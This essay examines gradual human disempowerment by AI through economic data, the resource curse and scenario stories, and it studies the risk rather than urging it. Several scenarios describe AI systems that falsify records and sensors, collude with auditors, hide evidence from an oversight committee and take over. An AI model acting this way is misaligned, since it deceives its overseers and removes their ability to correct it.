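Suppose automation moves income from workers to AI companies. The government comes to depend on those companies for tax revenue, so it hesitates to regulate them. The companies spend some of their new income on lobbying and persuading the public, and voters become more favourable to automation. New laws then make it easier to automate more jobs, which moves more income to the companies.

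How far this goes depends on the strength of the links. Suppose automation directly removes 10% of people's influence over each of the three systems. Suppose also that each system loses a further *k* points for every point that the other two lose on average. The loss in each is then:

loss = 10% ÷ (1 − *k*)

| *k* | Loss of influence over each system |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
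| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

A negative *k* means people who lose influence over one system defend themselves harder through the others. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a positive *k* but do not estimate its size.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this argument includes only feedback that makes the loss worse. He argues that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have responded to technology in the past. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make even a sound bank fail by withdrawing their money. Likewise, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from social reactions to this expectation as well as from AI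 itself.

There is already some sign of such a response. The US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). This counts against versions of the argument in which nobody notices or resists. It is weaker evidence about the later stages, because these voters still had jobs, paid taxes and staffed the government they were voting for. Resistance also has to succeed, and Jedlička claims that the future could branch in many directions, which include some where it fails.

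### What the labour share can show

If the economy were becoming less dependent on people's work, workers' share of national income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues cite a US labour share that stayed near 60% for a century. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). These two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that workers have lost ten percentage points.

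The 49.6% covers only what employers pay their employees. That share peaked at 58.4% in 1970, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

Estimates that put labour's share of GDP at around 60% usually include part of what self-employed people earn. A baker who owns her shop earns income partly from her work and partly from her investment in the ovens, so statisticians have to estimate the split. The Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* is one such series, but it starts in 1950 and so doesn't cover a full century.

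The best-known US measure of the labor share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is narrower because it leaves out households, farms and government (Mullin, 2019, *Three Measures of Labor's Share*). It stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, then fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

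*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by the economists DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that all these figures make workers look worse off than they are. They point out that about 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and nearly 10 cents goes to sales taxes, tariffs, corporate taxes and the like. None of this money reaches workers or investors, so they prefer to use net income, which excludes it.

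| Measure of the US labour share | Around 1970 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 58.4% | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Pay including the self-employed, as a share of GDP | 64.9% | 56.8% (2023) |
| Same, for businesses other than farms | 60–65% | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employees' pay as a share of net income | about 75% | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

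All four have fallen by at least six points. DiSalvo and York add that the share of net income was about 69% in the late 1940s, so today's level is not new, contrary to headlines about an unprecedented low. The large fall since the 1970s still needs an explanation.

Even the unadjusted share has been below half before. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts it at 49.5% for 1929, the year records began. International Business Times describes 2026 as on track to be the first year below half since records began, but it would be the first since 1929.

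Most of the fall in employees' share of income came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Employees received 56.6% of gross income in 2000 and 52.2% in 2014. By 2025 the share was 50.9%, according to revised figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so 4.4 of the 5.7 points were lost years before firms could buy the language models they use now. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that the latest decline resembles earlier ones, both in how the share moves with the business cycle and in how activity shifts between firms. Part of the long fall may also have come from recording income from work as profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, on the blog econjared, cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this accounts for about a third of the fall.

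AI could still be adding to the fall. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but that AI may already be substituting for labour in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers. He thought much would depend on whether AI became a cheap commodity, like the internet, or enriched the owners of a few winning companies.

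Even if AI caused a fall in the labour share of income, that would not by itself show that machines had displaced human judgement. A car factory that buys welding robots pays less in wages, but the same managers still decide which cars to build. The labour share can also stay the same when a system takes over the decisions, as in a bank that keeps all its officers on full pay but gives them only ninety seconds to review each file.

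The labour share is better evidence of how much firms need people's work, which is what Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on, but it can mislead even about that. DiSalvo and York note that every dollar of tariff revenue lowers labour's share of gross income, although a tariff doesn't make workers dispensable.

### Oil and the need for taxpayers

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals instead of from their people's work. Countries rich in these resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI that can replace human labour to have a similar effect on governments and companies everywhere.

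Some argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. For example, a school place might cost a government £60,000 and raise the pupil's lifetime earnings by £300,000. If the government taxes those extra earnings at 30%, it gets £90,000 back. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to £100,000, the government gets back only £30,000 and loses money on every pupil. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school, but one that feared its voters or cared about children might keep it open.

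Resource-rich countries have followed both paths. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

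So rulers who do not need to tax their people sometimes treat them well. Eibl and Hertog explain this by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down uprisings with cheap autonomous drones. Omanis also became much healthier without gaining the power to choose their ruler, which shows that welfare can improve without political power, though the displacement argument sometimes treats the two as one. Oman is therefore reassuring to anyone who values control only for what it secures, but not to anyone who thinks people ought to govern themselves.

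Norway is the best counterexample. It found oil, stayed democratic and saved the proceeds in a public fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway had before it found oil: a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and active media. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already highly democratic did not.

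This is evidence against the idea that governments serve people only when they need their taxes. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army, so its citizens keep the second source of influence. Rulers of the autocracies also need people to serve as soldiers and police. Oil states therefore show what happens when a government needs people less, but AI might reduce that need much further.

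The comparison with the resource curse may also exaggerate the danger. Some of the curse comes from unstable oil prices and from armed groups fighting over mines and wells, which have little to do with who pays taxes. Oil is also found only in particular places, whereas AI could become cheap enough for small businesses and citizens' groups to use.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. By this measure, most rich countries are still far from the condition Drago and Laine fear.

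### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring any loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of people, and studying how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

Proposed measures for the economy include AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and how often AI makes important corporate decisions. For culture, they include how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These figures would show when a bank's officers approve everything the AI recommends, which labour's share of income does not show.

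Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment but have not settled what to look for. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment in individual exchanges, but not its effect on institutions. A task force appointed by Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh is exploring what AI may mean for the economy, according to Reuters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military systems alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Without one, it is hard to tell useful help from harmful replacement, or to say when a government should intervene.

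Kulveit and colleagues consider limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and by restricting what AI systems may own or do in markets. Europe has tried requiring oversight in its privacy law, and its AI Act will go further once its oversight duties apply. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that such rules are more likely to keep a person in the process than to preserve that person's influence over the decision. A country that adopts stronger limits alone may also lose business or military advantage to countries that do not, so Kulveit and colleagues think those limits would need international agreement.

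They suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems whose workings people can understand, and AI delegates that act for individuals. A delegate might compare lenders for the baker, challenge a refusal and answer a public consultation on lending rules, all much faster than she could. She would need a way to tell whether it was representing her. Her satisfaction would be a poor guide, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs.

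The proposed higher taxes on AI revenue, spent on people and on keeping them involved, would replace lost wages. They would also make the government's budget depend on AI companies, as an oil state's budget depends on oil. For this reason, Drago and Laine want both an economy centred on human labour and institutions strong enough to share the gains. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies, much as Norway's fund holds its oil wealth, would give citizens a claim on profits that did not depend on their jobs. That claim would be only as secure as the courts and elections that protected it, which Norway had in place before the oil money arrived.

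## The futures that authors describe

A society might cope with fast decisions, misleading measurements or lost skills if it faced them one at a time. Several authors have written stories in which these problems occur together, and in some of the stories everybody dies. The stories set out the steps in order, so a reader can see when people could still have changed course, but they are not evidence that any of this will happen.

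### Audits of audits

In 2021 Christiano told a story about a world that works hard to measure the right things. It begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, and other AI systems decide which of these to finance. Investors fear missing out, and the US government fears falling even a few years behind China.

In this scenario, the work soon becomes too complicated for people to evaluate directly. Engineers cannot tell why one robot design is better than another, and investors cannot follow the forecasts behind a deal. So people judge the work by its results, which look good: shareholders get their money, the products sell, and American cities survive the simulated wars.

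In some of these futures, the results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent sales that never happened. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise the adviser if anyone later discovers a fraud, and they also check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and film their offices, and they install a hundred other cameras in case somebody tampers with one. When untraceable drones threaten to make cities unsafe, new rules make somebody liable for every attack. Hardly anyone understands how the rules work, but people can see that nobody is dying.

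The repairs are weak against cheating that people cannot find. Suppose a system could cheat in 100 ways, and people would eventually discover 90 of them. If penalties stop those 90, the reports show no cheating, but the system could still cheat in the other ten ways.

Halfway through the story, people can still shut the factories down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Later, people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Ordinary AI auditors report that nothing is wrong, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms people understand.

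In this scenario, the AI systems eventually seize the sensors and data centres and permanently falsify the records to show only good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Better checks would have required people to anticipate dangers that no existing measurement showed, but machines were transforming the world every month, far too fast for people to do so.

Christiano considered this future atypical. In the story, making AI systems do what people want is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The systems also reliably learn the goal that their training rewards, which he thought would be surprisingly lucky. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points. It also felt a bit fast to him, because the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He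 thought it more likely that things would become chaotic much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft while people argued.

### Companies that trade only with each other

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the Production Web, a multipolar scenario, in which many powerful AI systems or AI-run companies act at once and none dominates. It lacks the elaborate checks described above.

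One scenario starts with software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage staff directly and even settle quarrels among them. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Together they supply materials, land, buildings, electricity and robots, until they need nothing from companies outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

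In this economy, human-run banks process payments too slowly for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and government auditors can no longer trace the payments. In another version of the story, the banks automate and keep the business, while governments demand detailed reports. Countries that require less reporting attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

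In one scenario, each company roughly maximises production. Its exact goals are whatever its software learned during the early boom, and nobody can read them. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting wonderful goods at very low prices.

Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. In the version with automated banks, governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

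The end of this story is less convincing than the beginning. Competition explains why a company would automate its management, but it doesn't obviously explain why governments with armies would let companies fortify their factories, or do nothing for several years as the water ran out. The pressure to carry on would have to be much stronger than in Christiano's story, where people at least respond to each warning. Authors also dispute whether companies that still obeyed their shareholders could end up this way.

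### The same end in two years

Critch's Flash Economy removes some of that difficulty by giving people less time. A fictional company launches a digital currency and encourages people to use it by giving away software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build organisations that run without people and earn commission on the deals they arrange. Five of these organisations exist after 30 days, and dozens after 60.

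By day 90 many of the AI systems can predict how companies and stock markets will behave. Some run anonymous news sites, where they publish true information chosen to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and within six months they are building mines and fortified factories. One starts a free housing programme that completes 100,000 homes a day by the end of the first year. It gives cars and yachts to existing homeowners, whose houses are losing value, to discourage them from asking for regulation.

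Governments hesitate because this looks like good news. In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the planet with factories that each build five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People realise what is happening within months, but it is already too late, and the story ends the same way as the Production Web.

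In this scenario, speed is the main cause of the displacement of human judgement, and competition is a lesser one. Apart from well-connected executives and intelligence agencies, few people notice how much of the economy the new organisations influence.

Critch also sketches a war in which speed matters even more. Two countries each build a system to detect an attack by the other. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens, but they have public orders to retaliate with everything if the system reports an attack, so they have nothing to decide. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions.

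### Rich without influence, or unable to buy food

Kulveit and colleagues describe two conditions in which people could end up, without dates or invented companies.

In relative disempowerment, people are rich but do not control the direction of society. They live on investments, government payments or a basic income while their share of earnings from work falls towards zero. The economy grows quickly, but almost all of it eventually serves AI operations unrelated to human needs. Crime and petty corruption fall. Citizens still vote, but the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

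Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work with modern tools and reach wider audiences than before, yet their cultures have little influence over the states where the artists live. Human culture could likewise flourish in a world that AI systems mostly shape.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich. Suppose a household earns £30,000 a year and spends £12,000 of it on food, energy and housing. Its income doubles to £60,000, but AI companies bid for the same land and electricity, and the cost of those necessities rises sixfold to £72,000. The household's income could buy far more entertainment than before, but it would no longer cover the same food, energy and housing.

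Competition for land could move people from relative to absolute disempowerment. Factories can make more televisions when demand rises, but nobody can make much more land, so whether a family can afford land depends on how much richer the other bidders are. A government could reserve farmland and housing for people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need their citizens less and less, which would give them less reason to do so. They also describe absolute disempowerment in politics, where a state treats human decisions as a security risk and removes people from decision-making.

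Kulveit and colleagues would consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if it lowered nobody's quality of life, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends.

### Officials who take the machine's advice

The best-known recent story is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system called Agent-4 that does most of its research. In autumn 2027, staff find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using it. A Chinese rival is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

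Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Senior members of Congress, the cabinet and the armed forces get access to Agent-5, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It is better than any human adviser at explaining complicated problems and finding solutions. It also plays down arguments for actions against its interests, and makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to intervene.

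AI 2027 has two endings, and in one of them December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. By mid-2028 an AI system called Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Older models and other copies of Agent-5 nominally monitor it. In 2029 leaders still appear to be in charge, most diseases have cures, and people receive a luxurious basic income. In 2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

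This is an AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals come to make the most consequential decisions. The scheming distinguishes it from a scenario in which loan officers stop reading files. But Agent-5 gains its influence by ordinary means, giving good advice and trading favours, without needing hypnotic powers of persuasion. The takeover also depends on a single close vote, whereas Critch's process would reach the same end whatever one committee decided. In a second ending, the committee chooses at the same meeting to slow down, and people remain in control.

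*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures that civil servants can use to test their policies. In the fourth, AI can do most remote office work from 2029, and officials and managers defer to systems that generally act as their operators intend. People keep the final say on major strategic decisions, but "override AI less and less". In the fifth, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and has hidden goals. People almost always approve its recommendations, which they struggle to understand, and this gives the systems more freedom to pursue those goals.

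GO-Science gives AI the same level of ability in the third and fourth scenarios. But in the third, people remain involved in most tasks for legal, social and practical reasons, and because there is not enough computing power to automate everything. An AI system's ability therefore does not by itself determine who makes the decisions. However, many workers in this future cannot do their jobs when the AI fails, and GO-Science warns that the reasons for keeping people involved may apply to fewer occupations over time.

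Sahoo sets a similar story around 2049, in which elections continue but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend. In his simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. If people can contest decisions and serious problems are guaranteed attention, reaching that point takes 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from his model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about how long any real government has.

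### The stories side by side

| Story | Pace | Who decides | What the systems pursue | When people can no longer turn back | How people end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2021 story | About three years | Executives and officials, on machines' advice | No reports of trouble | Gradually, as they lose the ability to recognise real warnings | Dead or powerless |
| Production Web | Several years | Boards in name, software in practice | Production | Once defended factories supply their basic needs | Extinct |
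| Flash Economy | About two years | Organisations run by software | Production and trade | In the second year | Extinct |
| Relative disempowerment | Gradual, no dates | Voters and politicians in name | Mostly goals irrelevant to people | No point given | Rich, with little influence |
| Absolute disempowerment | Gradual, no dates | AI systems, with people shut out | Growth or survival of AI-run institutions | No point given | Short of necessities, perhaps extinct |
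| *AI 2027*, race ending | Under three years from the vote | Officials in name, Agent-5 in practice | Power and safety for Agent-4 | Around the end of 2027 | Nearly all dead in 2030 |
| GO-Science, fourth scenario | By 2030 | People approve, but rarely override | What their operators intend | No point given | Many unemployed, all with less influence |

The systems' goals affect how long things go well. Christiano's systems have to keep every camera and report looking good, so they cannot openly harm people until they can control what the cameras show. Critch's companies can start using up the water as soon as nobody can stop them. A better proxy therefore delays the failure but also makes it harder to foresee.

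### How likely the stories are

None of these authors gives a probability for an entire scenario. Critch takes no position on how fast events could really move, but he finds it particularly plausible that many AI systems would be involved rather than one. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of disempowerment substantial. GO-Science deliberately omits likelihoods, and its scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new in response.

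The front page of *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal but calls the scenario one of many possible futures. The authors first wrote an ending in which nearly everyone dies, because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wrote a second ending to show how people might stay in control. They say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

The scenario gives dates, so people can check it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. By November the group was more worried. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from a METR estimate that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company in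 2027 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The scenario puts that in August 2027.

These checks support the scenario's technical timetable. They don't show whether a committee would keep using a system it had reason to distrust, or whether ministers would follow the system's advice.

A detailed story is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates, because every added detail is another thing that has to come true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that competition will cost people control of the economy. Suppose that 40% of the ways this could happen begin with management software, that companies abandon the banks in half of those, and that a quarter of what remains ends with the loss of farmland and water. The chance of the full story is then:

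30% × 40% × 50% × 25% = 1.5%

A reader who finds the story absurdly unlikely may be right about the 1.5%, but that is not an argument against the 30%. It is more tempting to overestimate the story's probability, because people tend to judge vivid stories more probable than vague ones, even though the details that make them vivid also make them less probable.

Christiano's percentiles show the same effect. If the difficulty of the problem, the competence of society and the badness of the outcome were independent, the probability of a future at least as far from his expectations on all three would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. But a harder problem makes a bad outcome more likely, so this range is only a rough guide to how unusual the combination is.

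Authors can also abuse this defence. If they dismiss every refuted detail as inessential, no evidence could count against the general claim. The steps that the stories share are the fair targets for criticism.

### Steps that recur

In every story, AI brings large benefits, such as free houses, cheap goods or better medicine, before people lose control. Anyone who holds back while others go ahead loses customers, investment or a war. People also keep their formal powers after they have stopped using them effectively. Nearly all the stories also depend on AI systems being opaque, but GO-Science's fourth scenario depends on this less because developers there can partly verify how the systems reason.

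The stories differ on whether AI systems must deceive anyone, whether one system must dominate and whether people must die. A critic could therefore rebut *AI 2027* by showing that AI systems will not scheme, but this would not rebut relative disempowerment. Showing that countries can agree to slow down together would rebut much more, because Christiano's story and the race in *AI 2027* both depend on countries failing to do so.

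The benefits come first in all these stories, so ten years of rising incomes and better public services would be consistent with them and also with a future in which nothing goes wrong. A government could learn more by switching off a useful AI system for a week, with proper preparation, to see whether its staff could keep the service running.

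## Whether AI that serves its owners would prevent the loss

If researchers solve intent alignment, every AI system will try to do what its owner wants. The bank's directors could then ask their system what its lending is doing to the town, and it would tell them. Ministers could ask where automation was heading, and AI negotiators could look for a deal to stop a harmful trend in time. People who can see a disaster coming and have very capable help should be able to avoid it. If that is right, a lasting loss of control requires misaligned systems after all.

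Christiano raised this objection in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted in March 2021.

### Why an obedient firm would hurt its shareholders

In Critch's Production Web, automated companies trade with one another and eventually use up what people need to live. Christiano asked at what point an aligned company would act against its shareholders. Like the companies in Critch's scenario, it would automate completely, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it produces so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, a system that served its shareholders would work as hard to secure these for them as it had to build factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have explained the problem to the board.

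Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly at first, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

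Small departures from what the board wanted could add up. If each decision kept 99.99% of it and the losses compounded, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. The losses need not compound, though, because a system that is really trying to serve the board has a reason to look for and correct its own errors.

Christiano did not accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. To him, a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a paradigm case of misalignment. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. By Christiano's definition, a system that hurries because the board told it to is still aligned, since it is trying to do what the board wants. It stops being aligned if it knows that the shareholders will die and carries on without telling them. Critch's story can therefore begin with aligned systems, but to end the same way it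 needs something that stops well-informed owners from changing course.

### Competing now and spending later

Critch also argued that competition favours companies that devote themselves entirely to acquiring resources over those that spend some on human ends, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this advantage was too small to matter. He estimated that if he saved 95% of his income while the world average was 99%, his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

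A simple model gives an even smaller fall. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income that its owner saves, then:

new share ÷ old share = *G*^(*s* ÷ *S* − 1)

Here *G* is how many times larger the economy has become, *s* is the owner's saving rate and *S* is the average rate. With *G* at 10,000 and *S* at 99%:

| Share of income the owner spends | Share of the economy she keeps, compared with before | Her wealth, compared with before |
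|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 9,100 times |
| 5% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 25% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |

Christiano expected that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy. That expectation places owners near the top of the table. An owner at the bottom is 100 times richer but has lost nearly all her influence. Her position resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

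The table assumes that owners can compete now and still direct the proceeds later. Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about this assumption. Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worried about what would happen early on. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them starts to put efficient business above everything else. Its culture pulls ahead, and the other copies it to keep up. The AI systems do what these groups want, but the groups no longer share their cultures' original goal, and they control the proceeds by the time there are any to spend.

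Christiano asked why such a group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as hard. Critch answered that the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves did. Christiano could not see why, since an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money. Critch replied that highly automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. He expected the parts of a company that bargained best to be those selected for speed and simplicity. He thought these parts would be less aligned with human survival, and that their shared interest in power would help them cooperate. But an aligned company would also automate completely, as Christiano had pointed out, so it could presumably negotiate just as fast.

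The premise can fail in a simpler way. One commenter observed that a company can raise its share price by harming the society its shareholders live in. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company gets a thousandth of the extra profit but lives with the same harm as everyone else. Later dividends may not be enough to restore what the company destroyed.

### A hundred banks with honest advisers

Suppose 100 banks each have an obedient and honest AI adviser. Each bank can keep officers who review its system's loans, or it can let the system decide alone. A bank that stops reviewing takes £10 million of business from the other 99. It also costs every bank, including itself, £0.2 million, because fewer people in the market can catch mistakes before they spread. A bank's gain or loss then depends on what the others do:

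| | The other 99 keep their officers | The other 99 let the system decide |
|---|---|---|
| This bank keeps its officers | £0 | −£29.8 million |
| This bank lets the system decide | +£9.8 million | −£20 million |

Each bank is £9.8 million better off if it stops reviewing, whatever the others do. So all 100 stop, and each ends up £20 million worse off than if none had. The advisers predict this correctly, but a bank that slowed down alone would lose more.

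Honest advice still helps, because every bank knows that the other 99 face the same figures and would also prefer an agreement. Several people in the 2021 discussion expected aligned systems to propose and negotiate such an agreement themselves.

A binding agreement changes what each bank gains by handing decisions to AI. Suppose the fine for doing so is £20 million. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the expected fine is £10 million, just enough to outweigh the gain of £9.8 million. If they catch only a tenth, the fine has to exceed £98 million. The agreement also has to define review strictly enough to exclude an officer who spends ninety seconds on each file. Critch mentioned competition law as another obstacle, because it can stop boards from making such deals. A government could avoid that problem by imposing the rule itself.

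Banks that deal with each other every year might manage without fines if they all abandon the agreement as soon as they discover that one has broken it. A bank caught cheating within a year gains £9.8 million once and then loses £20 million a year, so cheating pays only if the bank values next year's money at less than a third of this year's. If the others take ten years to find out, cheating pays for any bank that values next year's money at less than about 89% of this year's.

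Agreements therefore depend heavily on checking, which may be hardest between countries. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, writes that one country's AI cannot confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting the other AI's code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets.

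Real companies and countries also differ from each other, unlike the banks in this example. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out in a reply to Davidson that there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperating, so the parties may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit them all.

### Whether governments would step in

The researcher Carl Shulman joined the 2021 discussion on Christiano's side. He argued that a handful of governments had enough power over companies, and over each other, to stop a process like the Production Web. They already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war. He expected leaders to act if honest AI advisers told them that they and everyone else would die. He thought reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk.

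Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would unintentionally die out this century because competing cultures kept reducing their control over their technology. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both numbers were personal guesses, and he said they had fallen over the previous three years.

Loyal AI advisers can also make mistakes. Another commenter imagined two countries whose systems threaten each other because they mistakenly predict that deterrence will keep the peace, and then start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably give control of their weapons to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough for the job to be able to forecast the danger.

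Christiano does not think alignment would make everything safe either. In 2021 he told AXRP host Daniel Filan that alignment accounted for perhaps half of the risk in the shift from human to machine thinking. The response to COVID-19 had also made him doubt arguments of the form "why wouldn't people just do the obvious thing?" He said societies can know about a serious problem and still fail to take steps that would have seemed obvious in advance.

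Shulman's argument is strong when the risk is extinction, which hardly any leader would accept, but weaker when the risk is a slow loss of influence. Davidson, in trying to defend the displacement argument, notes that leaders have much less selfish reason to stop if they will not die and will merely see the future's resources wasted.

### Whose orders the systems follow

The objection assumes that people will have obedient AI, but companies and governments will own the most capable systems. Kulveit makes this point in a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a brilliant system that represents you personally and runs in your garage, because before such AI exists, weaker systems will already have changed the institutions that build it, and those institutions will need people less.

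He also describes how people respond to the argument he made with Kulveit and colleagues. When he says people will lose economic power, listeners answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state will depend less on its citizens, they answer that democracy and culture will restrain it. When he says culture will drift, they go back to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all come to need people less at the same time. The post also suggests that staff at AI companies have professional reasons to avoid the subject, which may be true but is not evidence that the argument is correct.

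Davidson replied to the original argument in August 2025. He thinks its most convincing versions either rely on misalignment or leave power with a small group. Someone who loses her wages may still own shares, and AI can invest her money as skilfully as anyone else's. Governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He also doubts that mild misalignment would last, since the AI systems' owners could have millions of AI researchers work on fixing it. He guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

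In the replies to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answered that formal power often differs from real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, the monarchy's history resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one.

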